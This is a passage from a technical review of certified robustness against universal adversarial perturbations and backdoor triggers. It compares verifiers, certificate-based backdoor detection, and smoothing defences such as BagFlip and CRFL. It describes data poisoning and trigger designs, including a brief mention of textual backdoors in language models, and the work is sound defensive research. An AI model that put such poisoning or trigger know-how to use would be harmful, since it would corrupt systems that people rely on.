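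Once the network is trained, a backdoor trigger is one change applied to many inputs, so a certificate against UAPs should limit its effect. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this holds for only some backdoors. Others respond to a physical object or to something in the scene, which a certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover.

### Which triggers an ε-ball covers

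Instead of the largest change to any pixel, some certificates limit the number of changed pixels or the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change. The three measures rank triggers differently. For MNIST images, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Trigger | Largest change | ℓ2 length | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 5/255 | 0.55 | 784 |
| One white pixel on black | 255/255 | 1 | 1 |
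| White 3 × 3 patch on black | 255/255 | 3 | 9 |

An ε-ball covers the faint pattern once ε reaches 5/255. To cover the white patch, ε must be 1, and the ball then contains the δ that adds 1 to every pixel. If pixel values are capped at 1 (white), this δ turns every image plain white, so the network assigns them all the same class. With ten equally common classes, the worst-case UAP accuracy is at most 10%, whether or not the network has a backdoor. So even an exact verifier couldn't reveal the patch through this accuracy.

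Requiring the same δ for every image also excludes some faint triggers. If an attacker blends 98% of each image with 2% of a pattern, no pixel changes by more than about 5/255, but the change depends on the original pixel and so differs between images. A per-input certificate covers this trigger, whereas a UAP certificate, strictly speaking, covers only a fixed pattern added to every image. Pham and Sun expect blending to be easy to include in a verifier because it is linear. The pattern can then be the shared unknown instead of δ.

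### The certificate of a poisoned network

Zeng and colleagues trained Conv-small networks on MNIST with 20% of the data poisoned by either a faint blended trigger of size 5/255 or a bright BadNets patch of size 255/255. They then used their mixed-integer program to compute the certified UAP accuracy at increasing values of ε.

With the faint trigger, the certificate collapsed before ε reached 5/255, whereas clean Conv-small networks still certified 86% at 6/255.

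If the trigger worked, certified accuracy had to collapse by the time the radius reached 5/255. When a trigger in the ball makes the network assign nearly every image to one class, the true worst-case accuracy is close to that class's share of the images, about 10%, and a sound certified accuracy can't be higher. The collapse may have come earlier because a fainter copy of the trigger already works, or because the linear bounds are loose.

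When the trigger was the bright patch, the certificates looked the same as a clean network's, whether the network was trained from scratch on the poisoned data or trained clean and then fine-tuned on it. The certificates were still valid, but they gave no information about the patch.

A high certificate rules out some triggers. If the certificate covers 86 of 100 images at ε = 6/255, no added pattern up to that size can make the network misclassify more than 14 of the 100. If ten of the images already belong to the target class, the trigger succeeds on at most 14 of the other 90, or about 16%. The defender can compute this bound without the training data or any knowledge of how the network was trained. A low certificate isn't evidence of a backdoor by itself, since clean Conv-big networks had certificates of 0% at 8/255. The defender would need a clean network of the same design for comparison,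 which someone checking a downloaded model may not have.

### Looking for the target class

For bright triggers, Zeng and colleagues devised a different test. The defender has a suspect training set and no other clean images, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train ten ResNet-4B networks on the suspect data with different random seeds, using adversarial training with perturbations of up to 16/255.
2. Certify each network on 100 inputs of random noise, separately for each class.
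3. Average each class's certificate over the ten networks.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used several poisoning ratios, always with class 0 as the target. The target class had a noticeably higher certificate than the other classes, and its certificate tracked the share of poisoned images. Two other attacks gave similar results, so a high certificate in this test is a warning sign of a backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues explain the result by arguing that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on features that a small perturbation can destroy, so it relies more on robust ones. A bright patch that always comes with the same label is very robust, and the network learns it thoroughly. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why noise without the trigger should be classified as the target class. Some of the noise may resemble the patch, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

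Noise has no correct class, so a class's certificate presumably means the share of noise inputs that provably stay in that class under any shared δ. If so, the ten certificates can't add up to more than 100%, because each input has only one class at any δ. A high value for one class forces the others to be low, so the contrast between classes is weaker evidence than it appears. A clean network might also assign noise to one class more often than to others. Averaging over ten seeds would remove this bias if it varies from run to run, but not if it comes from the dataset.

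The test proves only how ten networks behave on 100 noise inputs. The conclusion that the dataset contains a backdoor relies on a pattern seen with one dataset, one network design and one target class, and Zeng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Pham and Sun describe backdoors that affect only images of one original class, and these might produce a weaker pattern. The test examines a dataset by training new networks on it, so it can't show that a network supplied by someone else is free of backdoors.

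### Patches of any brightness

Pham and Sun also search for a common perturbation, but they replace the ε-ball with a set that includes bright patches. Their verifier lets the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 square take any values from black to white and keeps the rest of each image fixed. The nine values are unknown but must be the same for every image. For K images and a target class, the verifier computes linear bounds and uses a solver to check whether any single patch could make the network assign all K images to that class. It repeats this for each of the 676 patch positions on an MNIST image.

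A backdoor can be dangerous without working on every image, so Pham and Sun add a statistical step. A trigger with success rate θ works on all of K randomly chosen images with probability θ^K. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 0.59, so if such a trigger exists, the verifier can prove safety for at most 41% of random five-image sets. If it proves safety for clearly more than 41%, there is probably no such trigger. They use a sequential test to decide when the evidence is strong enough. On one small network, the test needed 95 to 188 sets, depending on the target class.

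The verifier was run on 51 networks trained on clean MNIST data, with ten target classes each. In 455 of the 510 combinations, it ruled out a patch that works on all the selected images (up to 100). This guarantee is fairly weak because one image that resists every patch at a position is enough to rule out that position. The statistical step gives a stronger guarantee. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it cleared three of six networks for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine, though the larger networks took hours.

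Pham and Sun also searched for working patches. They recovered a trigger from each of the 33 poisoned networks whose planted backdoor worked on at least 80% of the images. But they also found two patches with the same success rate, for different target classes, on one clean network. They suggest that these patches are universal adversarial perturbations. A working patch therefore shows that a network is vulnerable but doesn't prove that someone tampered with it.

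### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over the predictions for many noisy versions of it. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy versions, so a clear majority stays the same. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies this to backdoors by treating training and prediction as a single function of the training set and the test image, and adding noise to both. The method certified little robustness, even on a subset of MNIST.

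Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, combine noise with bagging, which trains each voting network on a small random sample of the data. Suppose that a share R of the training images is poisoned and each network trains on k images drawn with replacement. A sample contains no poisoned image with probability (1 − R)^k, so poisoning can change at most

1 − (1 − R)^k

of the votes. Even a unanimous vote is safe only while this is below one half. With k = 100, R must be below 0.69%. In the MNIST experiments, plain bagging certified nothing above 0.66%. The small difference is what one would expect from estimating the vote from a finite number of networks.

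Bagging doesn't protect against the trigger in the test image, since even a network trained on clean data can misclassify a stamped image. BagFlip therefore also changes random pixels in the sampled training images and the test image. It guarantees that the vote gives the same class as it would with clean training data and a clean test image, for every poisoned training set and trigger within the limits.

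In the main backdoor tests, the attacker could change one pixel per image by any amount, a change that an ε-ball covers only at ε = 1. On MNIST 0s and 1s with 1.5% of the training images poisoned, BagFlip certified 96.5% of the test images. The earlier method *RAB* (2020), which adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, certified none. On two CIFAR-10 classes with 0.2% poisoned, BagFlip certified 29.2% and RAB again certified none. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, BagFlip's certificates were almost useless.

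These certificates apply to the vote, not to any one network in it, so the defender has to use the vote for every prediction. They are also probabilistic, because the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample. Zhang and colleagues train 1,000 networks and use a confidence level of 99.9%, so even if all 1,000 agree on an image, the defender can conclude only that the true share is above about 99.3%. This uncertainty comes from the random noise and is present even for a single given image. The 90% confidence in Zeng and colleagues' population theorem came instead from the random choice of images.

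The defender must also control the training, because the noise and sampling come before it. This is the main practical difference from the certificates of Zeng and colleagues, which apply to a finished network from any source but are useful only for faint triggers. Training the 1,000 MNIST networks took about 16 hours on one graphics card.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains only one model, using federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and a server combines their updates. After each round, the server limits the size of the combined weights and adds Gaussian noise to them. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model, and these copies vote. The certificate guarantees that poisoning the training data doesn't change the vote on a given test input, as long as the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poison and the size of the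 backdoor stay within certain limits. If the test input carries the trigger, the vote is the same as clean training would have given for that input with the trigger, which could still be wrong.

Most smoothing certificates treat each test image separately, although one poisoned training set has to cause all the errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use this restriction in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, with an integer program that finds the largest number of predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once. This program plays the same role for bagging as the k-UAP problem does for a shared δ.

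### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends smoothing to more kinds of data and attacks. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies language models against textual backdoors by adding noise to their fine-tuning data and test texts. The guarantee again holds only at a chosen confidence level.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines separate guarantees for training and prediction. Differential privacy limits how much a few changed training examples can affect the distribution of a random algorithm's output. The paper uses its accounting methods to track the effects of poisoning and of the trigger together. One example splits the training data into N parts and trains a network on each. Changing R training examples affects at most R networks. If the trigger alone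 can shift at most a share q of the noisy votes, both together can shift at most

R/N + (1 − R/N) · q

With 100 parts, ten changed examples and q = 0.2, this is 0.28, so in a two-class problem any class with more than 78% of the vote is safe. The full method compares the distributions in more detail and can certify smaller majorities. Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 included networks trained by a differentially private algorithm, which requires sampling many models.

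In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) set separate limits on the number of poisoned images, the changes to their pixels and labels, and the trigger in the test image. Their framework reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly and handles ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. With Gaussian noise, the certificate depends on the total distance between the clean and corrupted data. If a network trains on s poisoned images and every change has an ℓ2 length of at most 1, this distance is at most √(s + 1).

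Sampling helps because it reduces the distance in the formula. If 2% of 10,000 training images are poisoned, RAB trains on all 200 poisoned images, and the distance can reach 14.2. A random sample of 100 contains two poisoned images on average, which gives a distance of 1.7, and hiding the changes takes much less noise. On MNIST 1s and 7s, Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of the test images with 2% of the training images poisoned, whereas RAB certified none once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Rose and Oprea's limit of 1 covers the faint pattern and the single white pixel in the table of triggers, but not the white 3 × 3 patch. Their vote required training 10,000 networks.

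## How certified accuracies compare with per-input robustness and with attacks

Per-input robustness and worst-case UAP accuracy are both hard to compute exactly, so comparisons between them rely on limits. Verifiers give lower limits and attacks give upper ones:

per-input certificate ≤ per-input robustness ≤ worst-case UAP accuracy ≤ accuracy under a shared attack

A relational verifier such as RABBit gives another lower bound on worst-case UAP accuracy, usually higher than the per-input certificate. The higher bound alone doesn't prove that the shared attacker is weaker, because the per-input verifier may have failed to certify images that no perturbation can flip. Proving that also requires attacks tailored to each image. If those attacks flip 40 images out of 100, and a relational verifier proves that no shared δ flips more than 35, then a shared perturbation flips at least five fewer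 images than per-input attacks can. Most published comparisons only compare certificates with each other, so they mainly measure what each verifier can prove.

### Relational verifiers against strong per-input verifiers

RACoon's published gains of up to 22 points are over methods that don't split cases. Banerjee and Singh compared it with the input-layer formulation and with per-input bounds, but not with a per-input verifier that uses branch and bound. When Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit, they also ran three such verifiers on the same batches, with the same limit of a minute per image: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB (which bounds groups of neurons together) and GCP-CROWN (which adds cutting planes).

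The table gives the certified percentages for seven of the nine networks. All are ConvSmall except the one marked ConvBig. The last column shows RABBit's lead over the best of the three per-input verifiers.

| Network | ε | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | GCP-CROWN | Input-layer | RACoon | RABBit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 1/255 | 62.2 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 65.4 | 3.2 |
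| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5/255 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 59.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | 2/255 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI (ConvBig) | 2/255 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, natural | 0.07 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 84.8 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, SABR | 0.15 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, CITRUS | 0.15 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 1.6 |

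(Suresh and colleagues print a lead of 1.6 points for ConvBig, but their own figures give 1.4.)

The best per-input verifier beats both earlier relational methods on all nine networks, even though it doesn't use the fact that the perturbation is shared across inputs. Its lead over RACoon ranges from 0.8 to 28.4 points and averages about 13. RACoon is much faster, so it is still useful when only seconds are available. But given a minute per image, an ordinary per-input verifier would have produced a better UAP certificate in early 2024 than a method designed for UAPs.

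Averaging over the nine networks separates the effect of splitting cases from the effect of the shared perturbation:

| | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 55.0% (α-CROWN) | 70.3% (best of three) |
| Shared perturbation | 57.6% (RACoon) | 73.2% (RABBit) |

Splitting adds about 15 points in either row, while accounting for the shared perturbation adds less than 3 in either column. The two effects hardly interact, so RABBit's gain is roughly their sum.

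RABBit's lead also depends on which per-input verifier it is compared with. On the SABR-trained MNIST network, it is 13 points ahead of α,β-CROWN but only 3.2 ahead of GCP-CROWN, so most of the 13-point lead does not come from requiring the images to share one perturbation. The smallest lead, 0.6 points, is three images out of 500. Even these differences may overstate what the shared constraint contributes, because RABBit's strong branching also certifies some images individually.

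### Why RaVeN's comparison came out the other way

On the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network IBP-Small at ε = 8/255, Banerjee and colleagues found that RaVeN, which doesn't split cases, certified a higher accuracy than two per-input verifiers that do. RaVeN certified 37%, compared with 25% for MN-BaB and 16% for α,β-CROWN.

The time limits don't explain this, since the per-input verifiers had two minutes per image, twice as long as in the RABBit experiments. Hardware might explain some of it, because α,β-CROWN is designed to process many cases in parallel on a graphics card. Suresh and colleagues used a data-centre graphics card, whereas Banerjee and colleagues list only desktop processors. α,β-CROWN certified 9 points less than MN-BaB here, so it must have failed on some robust images.

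Batch size doesn't explain it either. RaVeN's batches had five images and RABBit's had 50. A larger batch should favour relational verification, because the expected worst-case UAP accuracy never falls as the batch grows. Larger batches do put RACoon at a disadvantage, because it tunes only six images jointly.

The choice of network and ε seems more important. A shared constraint can help only with images that the per-input verifier leaves uncertified. MN-BaB left 75% of the images uncertified on IBP-Small, while the best per-input verifier left between 16% and 45% in the RABBit experiments. RaVeN's 12-point lead is 16% of the images MN-BaB left uncertified, which is within the range of 4% to 20% for RABBit's leads, calculated in the same way.

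Splitting may also help less on a network like IBP-Small, because interval training leaves few undecided neurons. SABR and CITRUS also train with interval bounds, and on the CIFAR-10 networks trained with those two methods, the best splitting verifier beat RACoon by less than 2 points. If the same holds for IBP-Small, splitting would have improved RaVeN's results only slightly, and the two sets of results are compatible.

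It is still unclear whether RaVeN's 37% exceeds the true per-input robustness. MN-BaB averaged 23 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN 40, far below the two-minute limit. At most 19% of MN-BaB's runs could have used the full two minutes, although it failed to certify 75% of the images. A complete verifier that stops early without a proof has usually found a perturbation that changes the image's classification. If these averages, which cover several values of ε, are typical of 8/255, the per-input robustness is between 25% and about 44%, a range that includes RaVeN's 37%.

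The difference is clearer on the binary-string task. On the ReLU network, RaVeN's upper limit is 10 misread digits out of 20, compared with 18 for MN-BaB and 18.5 for α,β-CROWN, which both took more than 37 times as long. With only two classes, an attacker who can perturb each image separately may turn every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. A shared perturbation that makes every image look more like a 1 also makes the real 1s easier to recognise, so about half the digits tend to be read correctly. With ten classes, the attacker can push all the images towards one class, and only the tenth or so that already belong to it stay correctly classified. Relational verification therefore probably has a larger advantage on two-class problems than on MNIST or CIFAR-10 as a whole.

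On this task, α,β-CROWN did better than RaVeN on the sigmoid network at small ε, even though the version of α,β-CROWN tested couldn't split cases for sigmoid activations.

### Per-input verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Tools for per-input verification have improved since these experiments. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that α,β-CROWN had won every year since 2021, and it won again in 2026. The 2025 version added the clip-and-verify technique, which discards the parts of a case that the bounds already settle and tightens the bounds on the rest. On one group of control problems, this cut the total running time by more than half.

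None of the 25 problem sets in 2025 concerned a shared perturbation, though some included monotonicity, a property that relates two executions. The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, about 55 times as many as the largest network RABBit has certified. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, so its inclusion doesn't mean that tools could verify it against changes to every pixel.

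One problem set uses CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255 and two small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Its organisers removed every image that an attack with 1,000 random restarts could cause the network to misclassify, and every image that basic linear bounds could certify. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report for these transformers, one tool proved at least a dozen images robust in under 1.5 seconds each, while no other tool gave an answer. So for single inputs, better verifiers are still reducing the number of images that no attack has broken and no verifier has proved robust.

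Such progress could erase RABBit's smaller leads. A current per-input verifier may well certify more than RABBit's 84.8% on the natural MNIST network, where the 2022 technique GCP-CROWN reached 84.2%. But no per-input verifier can certify more than the true per-input robustness.

### Certificates beside attacks

No attack can push accuracy on a set of images below a sound certificate for the same set. Zeng and colleagues checked this with three attacks:

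- DF-UAP lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest rival score.
- Cos-UAP makes the network's outputs on perturbed images as dissimilar as possible from its outputs on the originals.
- Adv-UAP first computes an adversarial example for each image and then builds a shared perturbation from them.

On adversarially trained MNIST networks, the certified accuracy was below the accuracy under all three attacks, as it should be. This is only weak evidence that the software is correct, because a faulty certificate could be tens of percentage points too high and still be below the accuracy under attack.

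Zeng and colleagues also used the certificate to compare defences on the ResNet-4B network. FGSM and PGD denote adversarial training that attacks each image separately, in one step and in multiple steps respectively. Universal adversarial training (UAT) uses the same attacks to find one perturbation shared across images. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy under the three UAP attacks, and all figures are percentages.

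| Training | Clean, 16/255 | Certified | Attacked | Clean, 80/255 | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 99.03 | 0.33 | 98.62 | 99.03 | 0 | 26.46 |
| FGSM | 98.97 | 27.33 | 98.87 | 98.94 | 0 | 79.22 |
| PGD | 98.88 | 30.67 | 98.82 | 98.75 | 0 | 95.13 |
| UAT with FGSM | 98.99 | 24.00 | 98.82 | 99.20 | 0 | 96.68 |
| UAT with PGD | 98.99 | 28.99 | 98.89 | 99.02 | 0 | 97.50 |
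| IBP | 98.64 | 95.66 | 98.59 | 96.04 | 40.67 | 94.83 |

Zeng and colleagues label these as CIFAR-10 results, but that can't be right, because no robustly trained network of this size classifies 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The IBP-trained network in Xu and Singh's CIFAR-10 experiments reached only 49% at half the smaller radius. The label also conflicts with the paper's other CIFAR-10 results, in which an adversarially trained ResNet-4B has a certified accuracy of 0% at ε = 3/255, compared with about 30% here at 16/255. The figures look like MNIST results, since 99% accuracy is ordinary on that dataset.

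At ε = 16/255, the attacks lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every network, and two of the three slightly raise the accuracy of the IBP-trained network. Certified accuracy ranges from almost zero to 95.66%. Worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. That interval is 3 percentage points wide for the IBP-trained network, but it spans almost the entire range from 0 to 100% for the naturally trained one.

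The two limits come from different sets of images. Zeng and colleagues certified 100 images in each of three runs, so their averages are multiples of a third of a percentage point. Attack figures such as 98.62% are not, so they evidently come from a larger test set. The smaller set probably lowers the certified accuracies somewhat, but hardly by 70 or 98 points.

The certificate is also less useful for ranking defences than Zeng and colleagues suggest. At 16/255 it puts the six networks in the same order as the attacks do, apart from one tie. But the accuracy losses under attack differ by only hundredths of a point among the five trained defences, which is about as much as they vary between runs. At 80/255 the certificate is 0% for five of the six networks, so it can't rank those five, although attacks lower their accuracy by 1.5 to 72.6 points. Zeng and colleagues write that universal adversarial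 training (UAT) gives higher certificates than per-image adversarial training at this radius, but all four of those certificates are zero. UAT with PGD does do better than ordinary PGD training under attack, with a worst loss of 1.5 points compared with 3.6.

### Loose bounds or weak attacks

A large difference between certificate and attack can come from loose bounds or from attacks that miss a harmful perturbation.

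At ε = 16/255, loose bounds look like the main cause. The PGD-trained and IBP-trained networks lose almost the same accuracy under attack, 0.06 and 0.05 points, but their certified accuracies differ by 65 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to the tighter bounds that IBP training produces. The RABBit experiments show the effect of loose bounds more directly. On the same CITRUS-trained MNIST network, with the same images and ε, the input-layer formulation certified 41.6% of images and RABBit certified 74.6%, so the weaker method failed to prove 33 points of robustness.

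There is also good reason to distrust the attack results. On the FGSM-trained network at 80/255, DF-UAP and Adv-UAP each lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while Cos-UAP lowered it by nearly 20. Testing with only the first two would have made the network look almost immune. All three attacks date from 2020 to 2022, and nobody appears to have tried a newer one, such as the dynamic maximin attack of 2025, on the networks in the table.

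A low certificate can also be nearly right. The naturally trained network has a certificate of practically zero at both radii. At 80/255, an attack reduces its accuracy to 26%, so the certificate is at most 26 points too low for the population. At 16/255, it could be nearly 98 points too low. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the certified accuracy alone.

The verifier's output can help identify which cause is responsible. When the mixed-integer program finishes, it also returns the worst δ it found. Adding that δ to the images and running the network takes very little compute, and the resulting accuracy is another upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. If it is close to the certified accuracy, the certificate is close to the true worst case. If it is much higher, the bounds are loose at least at that δ, but the true worst-case accuracy may still be low because another δ may do more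 damage. This test would have exposed the loose bounds in the two-neuron example on which the input-layer formulation failed.

Suresh and colleagues compare RABBit's certificates with those of earlier verifiers, but not with attacks. Their results therefore show that RABBit is closer to the true worst case than those verifiers are, but not how close. On the natural CIFAR-10 network, for example, the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 65.4% up to the accuracy that remains under the best shared attack.

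### Whether per-input robustness is too strict

Like Banerjee and colleagues, Suresh and colleagues consider input-specific attacks impractical. Both cite universal attacks such as stickers on camera lenses, music that stops a voice assistant from recognising its wake word, and interference with wireless systems that use machine learning. When an attacker can't tailor perturbations to each input, many images fail per-input certification only because the certificate must cover perturbations that the attacker can't deliver.

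Training for per-input robustness also lowers standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained with SABR scores almost 11 percentage points lower than one trained with CITRUS. If attackers can use only shared perturbations, the protection gained in exchange is largely against per-input attacks they can't carry out.

But a UAP certificate assumes that the attacker uses exactly one perturbation, so it no longer applies if the attacker can choose between even two. In the three-input example, where the worst-case UAP accuracy is 1/3, an attacker who prepares both δ = −1 and δ = 1 and picks one after seeing the input can flip all three. This is much easier than computing a new perturbation in real time. For instance, a projector aimed at a road sign could switch between two patterns, though a sticker couldn't. Per-input certificates cover this attacker and any other whose perturbations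 stay within the ε-ball.

A per-input certificate also shows which individual images are safe, and a system can compute one for a new image before acting on it. A UAP certificate of 65% guarantees that the network classifies at least 65% of the images correctly under any shared δ, but it doesn't necessarily show which ones, and they may differ from one δ to the next. For a single new image, both certificates concern the same property, so the UAP certificate adds no information.

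The choice of standard matters more for some networks than for others. On the nine networks Suresh and colleagues tested, certifying against the per-input attacker lowered the provable accuracy by at most 4.8 points, which seems a small loss for covering both threats. The loss was 12 points on IBP-Small, and on the binary strings a per-input verifier could guarantee only about two digits in 20, while RaVeN guaranteed ten. Running a strong per-input verifier first makes sense because every image it certifies is safe from both attackers. A relational verifier is worth the extra time if many images remain uncertified and the attacker is limited to one perturbation for all of them.
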